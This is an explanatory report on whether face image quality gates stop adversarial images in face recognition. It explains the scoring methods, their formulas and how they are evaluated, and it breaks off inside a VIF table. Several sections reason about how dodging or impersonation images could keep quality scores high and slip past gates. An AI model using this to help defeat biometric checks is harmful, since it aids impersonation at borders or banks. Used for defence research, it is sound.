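# Do face image quality checks protect face recognition from adversarial images?

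## What is a quality gate, and what is an adversarial face image?

A face recognition system compares a photograph of a face with one or more stored photographs and decides whether they show the same person. These systems are used to unlock phones, check travellers at borders and search for police suspects. Before comparing a photograph, many of them give it a quality score, a number that predicts how useful the image will be for recognition, and reject it if the score is too low. Methods for computing these scores are called face image quality assessment (FIQA), and the rule for rejecting low-scoring images is called a quality gate.

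Engineers added quality gates to reduce mistakes on blurred, dark and badly angled pictures. An adversarial image is one that somebody has deliberately made or altered so that a model gives a wrong output. Many operators already run quality gates, so it would be convenient if they also caught adversarial images.

### One image through the system

When a traveller stands in front of an automatic passport gate, the camera takes a picture and a face detector draws a box around the face. An alignment step then finds landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and rotates and scales the face into a standard position. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) cites a result in which alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a well-known recognition model, from 98.87% to 99.63%.

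Next an anti-spoofing model judges whether the camera is looking at a live face or at a print, a screen or a mask. The quality score and the gate follow. If the image survives both checks, a recognition network converts the face into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and the matcher compares this list with the embedding of the passport photograph. A common yardstick is cosine similarity,

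$$\text{sim}(e_1, e_2) = \frac{e_1 \cdot e_2}{|e_1|\,|e_2|},$$

which equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Above a set similarity, the matcher declares a match. (This threshold belongs to the matcher. The gate has its own.) A passport check of this kind is one-to-one, and the field calls it verification. Identification is one-to-many: the system runs the same steps and then compares the embedding with a whole database.

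The order above follows *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), where the attacks targeted a pipeline with all three checks and rejection at any stage counted as a failed attack. That pipeline is a cascade, so a rejected image never reaches the later stages. Other systems run anti-spoofing and recognition in parallel and combine the two results, and some have fewer parts. The surveillance pipeline in *A Lightweight Face Quality Assessment Framework to Improve Face Verification Performance* (Ibrahim, Alawar and colleagues, 2025) goes from detection to landmarks to quality score to embedding. It has no anti-spoofing stage, so the quality gate is the only check before the matcher.

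### The gate's rule, and what the score stands for

A quality gate accepts an image $x$ if $Q(x) \geq t$, where $Q(x)$ is the image's quality score and $t$ is the gate's threshold, and rejects it otherwise. Some scoring methods use a scale from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 100. Raising $t$ rejects more poor images but also more good ones.

International standards split image quality into character, fidelity and utility. *Face Recognition Quality Assessment Concept and Goals* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), written for the US standards institute NIST, explains the split. Character concerns the face itself. Heavy scarring or a thick beard can make a face hard to work with, however good the camera is. Fidelity is how closely the image resembles its source, so a blurred photograph has low fidelity. Utility is how useful the image is to a recognition algorithm. A sharp photograph of somebody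 looking sideways has high fidelity but, for most systems, poor utility.

NIST chose utility as the thing a quality score should predict, because it determines what happens in operation. There is an awkwardness in this, since a comparison always involves two images and the quality algorithm sees only one. Grother and colleagues get round it by fixing the second image in imagination. If $V$ is the matcher, the score $Q(x)$ should predict

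$$S = V(x,\, x_{\text{portrait}}),$$

where $x_{\text{portrait}}$ is a perfect passport-style portrait of the same person.

Under that definition, a quality score predicts how well an image matches its own subject, so it predicts false non-matches, where the system fails to recognise somebody it should. Grother and colleagues consider it less feasible to predict false matches, where the system confuses two people, because these should arise only when two faces really look alike. They mention that some images produce spuriously high match scores against strangers, for example when both people wear similar glasses, but set such effects aside as irrelevant to a quality standard. An attacker who wants to pass for somebody else is trying to produce such a spurious match score.

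*A Lightweight Ensemble-Based Face Image Quality Assessment Method with Correlation-Aware Loss* (Hamidi, Amirpour and colleagues, 2025) describes face image quality assessment (FIQA) as a "gatekeeper" that limits false matches as well as protecting accuracy. That may be true of accidental false matches between blurry faces, but it doesn't follow that FIQA also limits deliberate ones.

### Where operators put gates

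Grother and colleagues list photo acceptance as the main use of quality scores, where the system rejects a picture that scores too low and takes another. They consider this most valuable at first enrolment, when the system has no earlier picture to compare with the person's reference photograph. A bad reference also causes lasting problems because every later comparison depends on it. The international standard on face image quality covers enrolment, identity document photographs and live images that need an immediate answer, according to BSI's *Information technology biometric sample quality face image data*.

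The law requires a quality gate for the European Union's Entry/Exit System, which records short-stay travellers at the external border. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019) requires facial images to meet quality thresholds, and member states must assess each image at capture, before they send it to the central system. Slides from eu-LISA (2022), the agency that runs the central system, show a second check on reception. The software checks for seven kinds of fault, including a turned head, dark glasses and bad lighting, and then computes a score from 0 to 100 that predicts the probability of a successful match. The response to a score below the threshold is "Recapture if possible" rather than a flat refusal, but one-to-many searches use only templates (stored forms of the face) that score above the threshold.

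A quality gate also suits live video. Ibrahim and colleagues tested their filter on closed-circuit footage of about 600 people, collected with Dubai Police. The matcher wrongly rejected 13.19% of genuine comparisons without the filter and 0.04% with it. The second figure covers only the images that the filter let through, so discarded images don't count as failures. Even so, the filter seems to do a gate's job on ordinary poor-quality footage, though the experiment included no attacks.

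In police databases, the gate can prevent an image from being searched. Interpol's *Facial Recognition* warns that poor-quality images may not be searchable in its system. Futurescot's *Poor quality custody images risks facial recognition technology in Scotland* reports that Scotland's biometrics commissioner found a "sizeable portion" of custody images could not be searched through the UK's police face database because of the quality and resolution of pictures taken between 2019 and 2024. The commissioner worried that people already on file would go undetected.

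All these uses concern recognition errors. Security is a minor topic in the literature. In *Face Image Quality Assessment*, a survey of more than 60 publications, Schlett, Rathgeb and colleagues (2020) list "partial presentation attack avoidance" among the possible applications. They reason that a system that accepts images of any quality gives attackers more options. They add that FIQA alone cannot serve as full attack detection, because an attack image may have high utility.

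### What makes an image adversarial

Kilany and Mahfouz define an adversarial image as one altered to mislead a model. Attacks differ in what the attacker wants, what the alteration looks like and how much the attacker knows.

Most of the research covers attacks with one of two aims. In a dodging attack, which some authors call obfuscation, the person wants to avoid a match. In an impersonation attack, the person wants to match a specific other person. The person altering the image need not be a criminal. Someone can use dodging to keep their own pictures out of a recognition system, and *Phantom* (2026) is about protecting people's photographs from face-swapping software.

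An ideal quality algorithm would give a successful dodging image a low utility score, because low utility means that an image matches its own subject badly. Real algorithms have learned from blur, bad light and odd poses, so experiments are needed to show whether they react to an attack that leaves the picture sharp and frontal. Even an ideal algorithm isn't guaranteed to give an impersonation image a low score, for the reason Grother and colleagues give.

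As for form, the oldest type makes small changes to many pixels. Mathematically, the attacker keeps the altered image $x_{\text{adv}}$ within a fixed distance $\varepsilon$ of the original,

$$\|x_{\text{adv}} - x\|_p < \varepsilon,$$

where $p$ selects the way of measuring distance (the largest change to any one pixel value, say, or the root of the summed squares). Cao and colleagues call these attacks restricted, and the rest unrestricted. Unrestricted attacks change something that people can see but that leaves the content of the picture intact. A generative model may add make-up or shift the style of the photograph. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) reviews attacks that exist as physical things, including stickers, patterned glasses, real make-up and light projected onto the face.

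A small alteration can still be visible. *Phantom* notes that noise-based methods often leave visible damage, while make-up methods hide the alteration in a plausible look. A quality score might react to one but not the other, so results from one form of attack should not be assumed to hold for another without a test.

Kilany and Mahfouz treat invisibility to the human eye as part of the definition of an adversarial attack. Cao and colleagues dispute its importance. Many access-control cameras are unmonitored, so an obvious alteration carries little risk for the attacker, and in their survey of 50 people working in industry, respondents rated visible but easy attacks as the greater threat to commercial products. This report uses the broader definition, which includes visible alterations. Visibility is secondary for a quality gate, because the gate reacts to alterations that change $Q(x)$,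 whether or not a guard would notice them.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's structure and parameters. Without that knowledge, a black-box attacker must query the system or build the attack on a substitute model in the hope that it transfers. *StyleAT* (2026), a study of defences against style-like edits, adds a grey-box attacker who can see the recognition model but not the defence in front of it. This case matters most here because an attacker may know the recognition model perfectly without knowing that a quality gate exists. An attack that ignores the gate is a weaker test of it than an adaptive attack, which is designed to take the quality score into account.

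*StyleAT* also assumes that the attacker submits a digital file, as in an upload to social media or a remote identity check for a bank account. A physical attack must still work after a camera has captured it, despite any effects of blur and lighting.

### Presentation attacks and morphs

In a presentation attack, somebody shows the camera an artefact, such as a printed photograph, a phone screen or a mask, in place of a live face. A plain print of the account holder need not exploit any flaw in the matcher, which correctly matches the face to the account holder. The error is accepting the print as a live person, and the anti-spoofing model is meant to catch it. A good print can score well at the quality gate for the same reason that it matches well.

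A morph is a face image blended from two or more people that can match each of them. The usual concern is that two people could share one identity document. Morphing works because a matcher has to accept some difference between two photographs of the same person. It has its own research literature, and some papers, such as *Face Morphing Attacks and Face Image Quality* (2022), examine quality scores.

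NIST tests image quality, presentation attacks and morphs separately. In the conference slides *NIST FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)*, Yang (2025) sums up each evaluation as a question: "How is this photo bad?" for quality, "Subversive photo?" for presentation attacks and "Two people in one face?" for morphs.

These categories overlap, though. Adversarial glasses are worn in front of a camera, as in a presentation attack. Cao and colleagues presented printed portraits, an ordinary presentation attack, but under conditions that made the anti-spoofing model err, which is adversarial. *Ghost Attack* (2026) reports an optical attack that evaded face recognition, presentation attack detection and morph detection together. So any result about "attacks" should be reported with the model the image was meant to fool.

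### Three ways to measure a gate's protection

Studies of attacks report quality in different ways, and the differences can reverse the conclusion. Three quantities matter.

The paired change in score is $Q(x_{\text{adv}}) - Q(x)$, the score of an image after the attack minus the score of the same image before it. Pairing removes differences between people and cameras that are unrelated to the attack. Most papers report only the mean.

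The gate pass rate is the share of images with $Q \geq t$. To interpret it, we also need the pass rates, at the same threshold, of the same images before the attack and of genuine users' images. A gate that stops 60% of attack images is of little use if it also stops 55% of genuine users' images.

The joint success rate is the share of all attack images that pass the gate and also fool the rest of the system. For impersonation, this is the measure closest to what an operator wants to know. It needs more careful interpretation for dodging, because if a gate silently drops a picture from a watchlist search, the person goes unrecognised, as they intended. Rejecting an image defends against dodging only if it leads to another photograph or a human check.

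Here is an invented example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. An evaluator has 1,000 attack images and a gate with $t = 0.5$. Before the attack every image scores 0.52, so all of them pass. The attack lowers 700 images to 0.49 and raises the other 300 to 0.57. The mean change is

$$0.7 \times (-0.03) + 0.3 \times 0.05 = -0.006.$$

The attack lowers the pass rate from 100% to 30%, but the mean quality score falls just slightly, from 0.520 to 0.514. A reader who saw only the mean would wrongly conclude that the attack doesn't affect quality and that the gate is useless.

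If all 1,000 images instead score 0.90 before the attack and 0.60 after it, the mean falls by 0.30, fifty times as much as before. A researcher could fairly report that the attack badly degrades quality, but every image still scores above 0.5, so the gate rejects none of them.

Suppose further that in each case 800 of the 1,000 images would fool the rest of the system if there were no gate. In the second case, all 800 still succeed. In the first, at most 300 can succeed, since only 300 pass the gate. At least 100 must succeed, because only 200 of the 1,000 images fail to fool the system, so at least 100 of the 300 that pass are among the 800 that fool it. The joint success rate is therefore between 10% and 30%. Multiplying 30% by 80% to get 24% is correct only if passing the gate and fooling the matcher are independent. They may well be related, because a heavier alteration could both fool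 the matcher more often and reduce quality more. The evaluator therefore has to count the images that both pass the gate and fool the matcher.

Suppose 240 of 1,000 attack images pass the gate and fool the recognition system. That is 24% of all attack images, but 80% of the 300 that passed the gate. An author who divides by the 300 will report the same 80% success rate as with no gate, even though the gate stopped 560 of the 800 images that would otherwise have worked.

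In the simulated experiments of Cao and colleagues, the mean quality score fell from 0.6062 to 0.5946. Readers can infer little about the pass rate from this drop without knowing the threshold and the spread of scores. Cao and colleagues also report an overall success rate of about 94%, but they define it as a share of the images that had already passed the anti-spoofing model and the quality check, so it leaves out the images that those checks rejected.

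## How are face quality scores computed?

A mean quality score of 0.59 can be high or low depending on the method that produced it, because face image quality assessment (FIQA) methods use different scales and compute their scores differently. Some are trained to predict quality labels, some derive quality from the embedding, and some disturb the recognition model and measure how much its output changes. All of them are no-reference measures, meaning they need only the image itself when scoring it.

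These methods were designed for ordinary photographs. We can infer from each formula how an attack could change the score, but experiments may contradict those inferences.

### Learning from quality labels

NIST defines a quality score as a prediction of how well an image would match a perfect portrait of the same person. Hernandez-Ortega, Galbally and Fierrez (2019), in *FaceQnet*, approximated this score by using the best available photograph in place of the perfect portrait. They used software that checks passport-photo rules to pick the best picture of each person in VGGFace2, a large collection of face photographs. The recognition model FaceNet then compared each person's other pictures with the best one, and each comparison score became that picture's quality label. They further trained an existing face recognition network to predict the label from the picture alone. Its predictions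 correlated strongly with the accuracy of a commercial recognition system that was not used in the training. The later version in *Biometric Quality* (2020) takes its labels from three recognition models, which should make them less dependent on the quirks of any one model.

A label of this kind reflects the quality of two pictures. Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues (2020) object in *SER-FIQ* that one poor picture can therefore distort the labels of others. If the best photograph of somebody is blurred, all their other photographs are labelled as worse than they are.

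*SDD-FIQA* (2021) bases each training picture's quality label on many comparisons, so the label depends less on any single one. It collects the picture's similarity scores with other pictures of the same person and with pictures of strangers. The label is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of scores, which is the average distance by which one set would have to shift to become the other. In an invented example, a sharp picture scores 0.7 and 0.8 with its own subject and 0.1 and 0.2 with strangers. Each of the lower scores has to move up by 0.6, so the label is 0.6. A blurred picture with scores of 0.4 and 0.5 against 0.2 and 0.3 gets a label of 0.2. A regression network then learns to predict the label. According to *FROQ*, by Babnik, Jain and colleagues, LightQNet uses similar labels but keeps the network small.

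SDD-FIQA lowers a picture's quality label when the picture resembles strangers, but it makes those comparisons only during training. In use, the network predicts the label from one picture's appearance, so the method doesn't necessarily protect against impersonation. The network was trained on untampered photographs, and an attack that leaves the face sharp, frontal and well lit could leave the score almost unchanged. The score might instead change a lot, because FaceQnet and SDD-FIQA both build on recognition networks, and an alteration that disturbs the matcher may disturb a related network too. The design doesn't determine whether the score would then fall or rise.

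### Reading quality off the embedding

Engineers train a recognition model on millions of photographs, sorted by person. Training gives each person a direction in the embedding space, called the class centre, and pulls that person's embeddings towards it and away from other people's centres. Clear pictures end up close to their class centre and poor ones stay further out, and several methods use this difference to score quality.

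Meng, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *MagFace*, use the length of the embedding as the quality score:

$$Q(x) = \|f(x)\|.$$

Cosine similarity divides by length, so an ordinary matcher throws this number away. MagFace gives it a meaning through the training loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. For one training image whose embedding has length $a$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m(a))}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m(a))} + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}} + \lambda\, g(a),$$

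where $\theta_y$ is the angle between the embedding and its own class centre, the $\theta_j$ are the angles to the other centres, and $s$ and $\lambda$ are constants. The fraction measures how confidently the model picks the right person. The margin $m(a)$ grows with length and makes that task harder, while the penalty $g(a)$ shrinks with length. An image close to its centre can afford a long embedding, because it meets the stricter margin easily and pays a smaller penalty. For an image far from its centre the margin costs more than the penalty saves, so it settles at a shorter length. Meng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on $m$ and $g$, the best length rises as an embedding gets closer to its own centre and further from the others.

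The MagFace paper also sorted 100,000 images into eight groups by the length of their feature vectors and averaged the faces in each group. The average face grew more detailed from the shortest group (below 24) to the longest (36 and above). Images with a length of about 15 showed very noisy faces or no face. A sensible threshold for a MagFace quality check would therefore be in the tens, and a threshold of 0.5 would reject nothing.

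The matcher uses the embedding's direction and the quality score uses its length, and either can change without the other. In two dimensions, the embeddings (24, 7) and (7, 24) both have length 25, but their cosine similarity is only 0.54. An attack that turned one into the other would change the apparent identity without changing the quality score. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the best lengths for training images, not what happens to a new image under attack. An attack aimed only at cosine similarity doesn't constrain the length, so the quality score could rise or fall.

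Boutros, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *CR-FIQA*, measure how well a face sits in its own class relative to the nearest other class. They call their measure the certainty ratio:

$$CR = \frac{CCS}{NNCCS + 1 + \epsilon}.$$

$CCS$ is the cosine similarity between the embedding and its class centre, $NNCCS$ is its similarity to the nearest other class centre, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that keeps the denominator above zero. An image with similarities of 0.8 and 0.1 gets a ratio of 0.73, while one with 0.4 and 0.3 gets 0.31.

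Nobody can compute this ratio for a traveller at a passport gate, because the traveller wasn't in the training data and has no class centre. Boutros and colleagues therefore add a layer to the recognition network that predicts the ratio from the embedding, and train it alongside the rest of the network. The score estimates how well the image would have fit its class if it had been a training image.

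To check that the ratio behaves like a quality score, they computed it for about 500,000 training images of 10,000 people. As they discarded the images with the lowest values, false non-matches, measured with a different recognition model, fell quickly. Using only similarity to the image's own centre also reduced false non-matches, though less steadily. Similarity to the nearest stranger had little effect on its own. This is unsurprising because the test counted only false non-matches, whereas the stranger term is the one relevant to impersonation.

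Suppose somebody alters a picture of Anna so that it matches Beth, and the new embedding has a similarity of 0.2 to Anna's centre and 0.6 to Beth's. The ratio is 0.2/1.6, or 0.13, if the picture is labelled as Anna, and 0.6/1.2, or 0.50, if it is labelled as Beth. We can therefore use the ratio to detect the attack only if we already know whose picture it is. CR-FIQA has no such label when it scores a new picture, and its prediction depends only on the embedding. An altered picture with exactly the same embedding as a genuine photograph of Beth would get the same score as that photograph.

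Real attacks usually stop well short of reproducing the target's embedding, since they need only enough similarity to cross the matcher's threshold. An embedding that falls between those of two people may resemble that of an ambiguous photograph and get a low score. The quality model may also be a different network from the matcher, in which case a match in one is weak evidence about the embedding in the other.

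*ViT-FIQA* (Atzori, Boutros and Damer, 2025) computes the score with a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into square patches and repeatedly mixes information between them. The method adds a "quality token", an extra element that gathers information from all the patches. At the end, the patches produce the embedding, and a small layer turns the token into the score. The training target for the score is the CR-FIQA ratio. Across seven benchmarks, the method often came first or second on sets with difficult poses or mixed image quality, but it was weaker on AgeDB-30 and CALFW, which pair photographs taken years apart.

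Because the token is separate from the embedding, two images with the same embedding can get different ViT-FIQA scores. In principle, the score could therefore react to an alteration that the embedding does not reveal. But the token is trained only to predict the ratio on ordinary photographs, so there is no particular reason to expect that it will.

### Disturbing the recognition model

SER-FIQ needs no quality labels. It relies on dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Engineers normally use dropout only in training, but Terhörst and colleagues leave it on and pass the same image through the network $m = 100$ times. Each pass switches off different parts and gives a slightly different embedding $x_i$. If the embeddings agree, the image gets a high score:

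$$q = \frac{2}{1+e^{D}}, \qquad D = \frac{2}{m^2}\sum_{i<j} \|x_i - x_j\|,$$

where $\|x_i - x_j\|$ is the ordinary straight-line distance between two embeddings. There are $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, so for large $m$ the quantity $D$ is very nearly the mean distance between pairs. With a mean distance of 0.1, the score is $2/(1+e^{0.1})$, or about 0.95. With a mean distance of 0.5, it is $2/(1+e^{0.5})$, or about 0.76. Perfect agreement gives 1.

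If the embeddings have length 1, no two can be more than 2 apart, so any image, even one of static, would score at least 0.24. A gate threshold that suits another method with a 0-to-1 scale could therefore be useless here.

Terhörst and colleagues tested SER-FIQ on two sets of everyday photographs, Adience and LFW, with two recognition models, FaceNet and ArcFace. It worked best when the quality score came from the same model that did the recognition, and in that setup it beat six rivals by a large margin. Three of the rivals were general measures of image quality, and discarding the images they scored lowest often made recognition worse. Another was a commercial face quality product that did well with FaceNet but did not help with the newer ArcFace, perhaps because ArcFace already handles the faults that the product penalises. So a quality score that works for one recognition model may not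 work for another, even without an attacker.

The formula contains only the distances between embeddings of the same image. Suppose an attack shifts every one of the 100 embeddings by the same amount $v$. Then

$$(x_i + v) - (x_j + v) = x_i - x_j,$$

and the score doesn't change at all, however far $v$ has carried the image towards another person. An embedding that stays stable under random changes can score high even when it represents the wrong person.

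An attack wouldn't shift all the embeddings by exactly the same amount, but it could plausibly come close, because Terhörst and colleagues save time by applying dropout only in the last layers of the matcher's network. The earlier layers process the altered image once, and all 100 passes start from that result, which already contains the effect of the attack. But some attacks may work only through a delicate combination of features, which dropout could break up. The embeddings would then scatter and the score would fall. We can't tell from the formula which outcome is more common.

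Terhörst and colleagues mention attackers once. They write that in a system that checks that somebody is *not* on a list, quality assessment stops an attacker from getting in with a low-quality picture. This covers a person who avoids a match by being hard to recognise, but not somebody who submits a stable, high-scoring picture that matches the wrong person.

GraFIQs needs much less computation, with one forward and one backward pass through the recognition network. The backward pass computes gradients, which measure how much each part of the network would have to change to fit the image better, and the method calculates quality from their size. It uses statistics that the network's normalisation layers keep from training. Of the methods here, GraFIQs seems the most likely to react to an image that is unusual in some way other than blur or pose, because it measures how well the image fits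 the model. It could still miss an adversarial image that matches those statistics, or mark down a genuine photograph because it came from an unfamiliar camera.

FROQ computes a quality score using only the forward pass already needed for recognition. Babnik, Jain and colleagues noticed that recognition networks tend to respond more strongly to good images, so they average the lengths of the outputs of selected layers. They choose the layers using 500 calibration images. As with MagFace, an attack that produced strong responses for the wrong identity could score well.

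### FaceQAN: adversarial noise as a quality test

Babnik, Peer and Štruc (2022) say in *FaceQAN* that they were the first to link face image quality to adversarial attacks. They assume that a good image has an embedding that is hard to move. FaceQAN therefore runs a small, standardised attack on each image and scores the image by how well it resists.

The method first makes several copies of the image, each with a little random noise. It then alters each copy slightly, in the way that pushes its embedding away from the original embedding. The strength of the alteration is the same for every image, and nobody tries to make the matcher fail. Next, the method computes the cosine similarity $S_i$ between the embedding of the original and that of each altered copy. With $\mu_S$ for the mean of these similarities and $\sigma_S$ for their standard deviation (how widely they vary),

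$$q_{adv} = \frac{\mu_S + 1}{2}\,(1 - \sigma_S).$$

The score is high if the altered copies stay close to the original and all behave alike. Finally, the method flips the image left to right and computes the similarity $s_f$ between the original and its mirror image. A frontal face is roughly symmetrical, so a low $s_f$ suggests a turned head. The final score is

$$Q = (q_{adv} \cdot s_f)^p,$$

with $p = 5$ in the experiments.

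In another invented example, a robust image has $\mu_S = 0.9$, $\sigma_S = 0.05$ and $s_f = 0.95$. Its $q_{adv}$ is 0.90, the product with $s_f$ is 0.86 and the final score is 0.46. A fragile image with $\mu_S = 0.6$, $\sigma_S = 0.15$ and the same $s_f$ has a product of 0.65 and a final score of 0.11. Raising the product to a power spreads the scores over the scale without changing their order.

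The experiments used four benchmarks. LFW has 13,233 everyday photographs of 5,749 people, and XQLFW is a version of it with large differences in image quality. CFP-FP pairs frontal and profile views of 500 celebrities. IJB-C, the largest, has about 3,500 people and more than 15 million comparisons between images of different people. A recognition model called CosFace produced the quality scores, and three others (ArcFace, CurricularFace and ElasticFace) did the recognition, so the scores had to work for models that hadn't produced them. Another version of the experiments used the same model for both jobs.

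The FaceQAN paper compares FaceQAN with seven other methods by the recognition errors that remain as the lowest-scoring images are discarded, so lower figures are better. On CFP-FP with ArcFace, with up to 20% of images discarded, FaceQAN's figure was 0.96, against 1.30 for SER-FIQ, 1.74 for SDD-FIQA, 2.39 for MagFace and 3.83 for FaceQnet. The clear exception was CurricularFace on the same benchmark, where FaceQAN's figure was 2.45 and SER-FIQ's was 1.68. When FaceQAN used CurricularFace to compute its quality scores, its figure dropped to 1.25. SER-FIQ was strongest on XQLFW, but that benchmark was built using SER-FIQ scores.

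Removing the mirror-image step made the results worse in nearly every case, so part of FaceQAN's success comes from detecting turned heads rather than from adversarial noise. FaceQAN is also slower than SER-FIQ, taking 0.30 seconds per image compared with 0.11. In some settings, it ranked blurry frontal faces above sharp faces at an angle. That is right for a measure of how useful an image is for recognition, but would surprise anyone who expects a quality score to measure sharpness.

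The FaceQAN experiments don't show that the method can detect adversarial images. Babnik and colleagues rated only ordinary benchmark photographs, and used adversarial copies only to calculate the scores. To show detection, a researcher would have to score attacked and clean images and report how many of each fall below a threshold.

FaceQAN might give adversarial images low scores. After an attack, a further small alteration may move the image's embedding a long way, which would lower the score. A patch on one side of the face might also disturb the mirror-image comparison. But FaceQAN measures movement away from the image's current embedding. If the attack has moved that embedding deep into another person's region, small alterations may not move it far, and FaceQAN would then give the image a high score.

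### How researchers rank the methods

Face quality has no ground truth to compare a score with, so researchers judge a method by whether discarding its lowest-scoring images reduces recognition errors. They plot the errors on an error-versus-discard curve (called error-versus-reject in older papers), which falls quickly if the method is good. An evaluator first sets the matcher's threshold to give a chosen false match rate, typically one in 1,000 comparisons between different people. The curve starts with the false non-match rate on all the images. The evaluator then discards the lowest-scoring images, recalculates that rate on the rest, and repeats.

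If 50 of 1,000 genuine comparisons fail, the error rate is 5%. If discarding the 100 comparisons with the lowest quality removes 30 of those failures, 20 remain among 900 and the error rate falls to 2.2%. Discarding 100 at random would leave it at about 5%. Researchers summarize the curve of error rate against discard rate as a single number by taking the area under it, often only up to a discard rate of 30%.

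The curve depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring every score on a 0-to-1 scale would leave the curve unchanged, but a gate with a fixed threshold would reject more images. *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022) points out that a deployed system rejects images below a quality threshold, not a fixed fraction of them. An operator therefore can't use a high ranking to choose the threshold $t$.

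The ranking of methods also depends on the evaluator's choices. *Considerations on the Evaluation of Biometric Quality Assessment Algorithms* (2023) compared 200 combinations of starting error and maximum discard rate on face images. The ranking changed between combinations, and the choice of starting error mattered less when the curve covered more discards. Schlett and colleagues warn that connecting a curve's points with straight lines can mislead when many images share the same score.

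In 2026, Wani, Babnik and colleagues made a more basic criticism in *Beyond Error-vs-Discard Characteristic*. Two quality methods discard different images, so after the first step they are no longer tested on the same set. Wani and colleagues call this test-set divergence. It affects some people's images more than others, because discarding one photograph of someone who has ten in the test removes nine genuine comparisons, while discarding one of someone who has two removes only one.

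Their other complaint, threshold drift, concerns the matcher. In the usual procedure, the evaluator resets the matcher's threshold after every discard to keep the false match rate constant on the remaining images. The threshold then drifts differently for each quality method. When Wani and colleagues applied the drifted thresholds to the full test set, the false match rate was often several hundred percent away from its target. (Schlett and colleagues describe the curve with a fixed matcher threshold, so the drift is a feature of common practice rather than of every version.)

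Their alternative, Rank Consistency Evaluation, discards nothing. With the matcher's threshold fixed, it counts the false matches and false non-matches that involve each image. It ranks the $N$ images by this count, giving $R_E$, and by quality score, giving $R_Q$, and measures how well the two rankings agree:

$$RCE = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i w_i\,(R_E(i) - R_Q(i))^2}{(N^2-1)\sum_i w_i}.$$

The weights $w_i$ can give the worst images more influence. With equal weights, this is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement.

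Wani and colleagues tested 15 methods on five datasets with four recognition models. On the standard curves with AdaFace, FROQ had the best average rank, 3.6, compared with 6.2 for ViT-FIQA, 13.6 for FaceQAN and 18.4 for FaceQnet. Under the new measure, FROQ fell to the middle of the ranking and ViT-FIQA to the middle or below, while FaceQnet stayed near the bottom. eDifFIQA, which distils a slow method based on an image-generating model into a faster one, ranked first.

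The criticism about comparability seems right, but it is less clear that the two flaws explain the new ranking. Wani and colleagues also tried versions of the curve that hold the matcher's threshold constant, or discard genuine and stranger comparisons in equal proportion, and the rankings stayed largely unchanged. The new measure also uses the order of all the images, whereas the summary of the curve covered only the first 30% of discards, which is closer to what a gate does. It also counts errors without dividing by the number of comparisons, so a person with many photographs can accumulate more of them. Wani and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on the matcher's threshold, the recognition model and the weights. An operator choosing a gate would do better to test a few methods on their own cameras and matcher than to trust either table.

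The photographs in these evaluations may be blurred, dark or taken decades apart, but nobody has altered them to fool a matcher. Two quality methods that rank ordinary photographs in the same order would have identical curves, even if one gave every impersonation image a score of 0.9 and let them all through a gate, while the other gave them 0.1 and stopped them. The curve usually plots false non-matches, which include successful dodges, so adding dodging images to the test would show whether discarding low-scoring images removes them. Adding impersonation images wouldn't help in the same way, because a successful impersonation is a false match. Rank Consistency Evaluation does count false matches, but so far only accidental ones.

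## What does Visual Information Fidelity measure, and can a gate use it?

Papers on adversarial images often report how closely the altered image resembles the original. Visual Information Fidelity (VIF) is one measure of this. It is a full-reference measure, which means it compares an image with the original it was made from, whereas a face quality score rates one image on its own. The two are easy to confuse because both are called "quality" and both usually lie between 0 and 1.

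Sheikh and Bovik introduced VIF in *Image Information and Visual Quality* as an automatic substitute for human ratings of compressed, blurred or badly transmitted pictures. They did not design it for face recognition or security.

### How VIF measures surviving information

VIF estimates how much information a viewer could get from the original picture and how much of that information the damaged copy still provides, then divides the second amount by the first. The calculation needs a model of photographs, a model of damage and a model of the viewer.

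The model of photographs starts with a wavelet transform, which splits an image into layers called subbands. Each subband holds detail of one size and direction, such as fine vertical edges, as a grid of numbers called coefficients. These are close to zero where the picture is smooth and large where it has edges or texture, and large ones tend to cluster. Sheikh and Bovik capture this by writing each coefficient as

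$$c = s\,u,$$

where $u$ is a random number from a bell curve with variance 1, and $s$ is the local strength of the detail. The signal variance at that spot is then $S = s^2$. (They actually work with blocks of nine neighbouring coefficients, but one is enough to show the idea.)

Damage turns the coefficient $c$ into

$$d = g\,c + \text{noise of variance } v.$$

The gain $g$ is below 1 if the picture has lost contrast or fine detail, as in a blur, and above 1 if its contrast has been boosted. Grain raises $v$. Real damage is more complicated, but Sheikh and Bovik only need a mixture of blur and grain that would annoy a viewer about as much as the real damage does. They concede that the approximation is poor for heavily compressed JPEG pictures.

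To find $g$ and $v$, they compare the two images in small windows and fit a straight line:

$$g = \frac{\text{Cov}(c,d)}{\text{Var}(c)}, \qquad v = \text{Var}(d) - g\,\text{Cov}(c,d).$$

So $v$ contains everything in the altered image that isn't a scaled copy of the original, including both random grain and computed adversarial patterns.

The viewer's eyes and brain add some noise of their own, with variance $n$, to every picture. Without it, the formula would assign infinite information to an undamaged picture. For one coefficient, the ratio is

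$$\text{VIF} = \frac{\log_2\!\left(1 + \dfrac{g^2 S}{v+n}\right)}{\log_2\!\left(1 + \dfrac{S}{n}\right)}.$$

To score a whole image, Visual Information Fidelity sums the top and bottom of the fraction separately over all positions and subbands, then divides. The division matters because images differ in how much information they contain. In Sheikh and Bovik's example, a damaged copy that gives the viewer 2.0 bits per pixel has kept nearly all the information if the original had 2.1, but has lost most of it if the original had 5.0.

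### A worked example

For a single coefficient with the illustrative values $S = 100$ and $n = 2$, the denominator is $\log_2 51$, or 5.67. If an alteration halves the gain and adds no noise, the numerator is $\log_2 13.5$, or 3.75, and VIF is 0.66. The table adds other alterations and gives the mean squared error of each (the average squared difference between the original and altered coefficients).

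| Alteration | Mean squared error | VIF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 |
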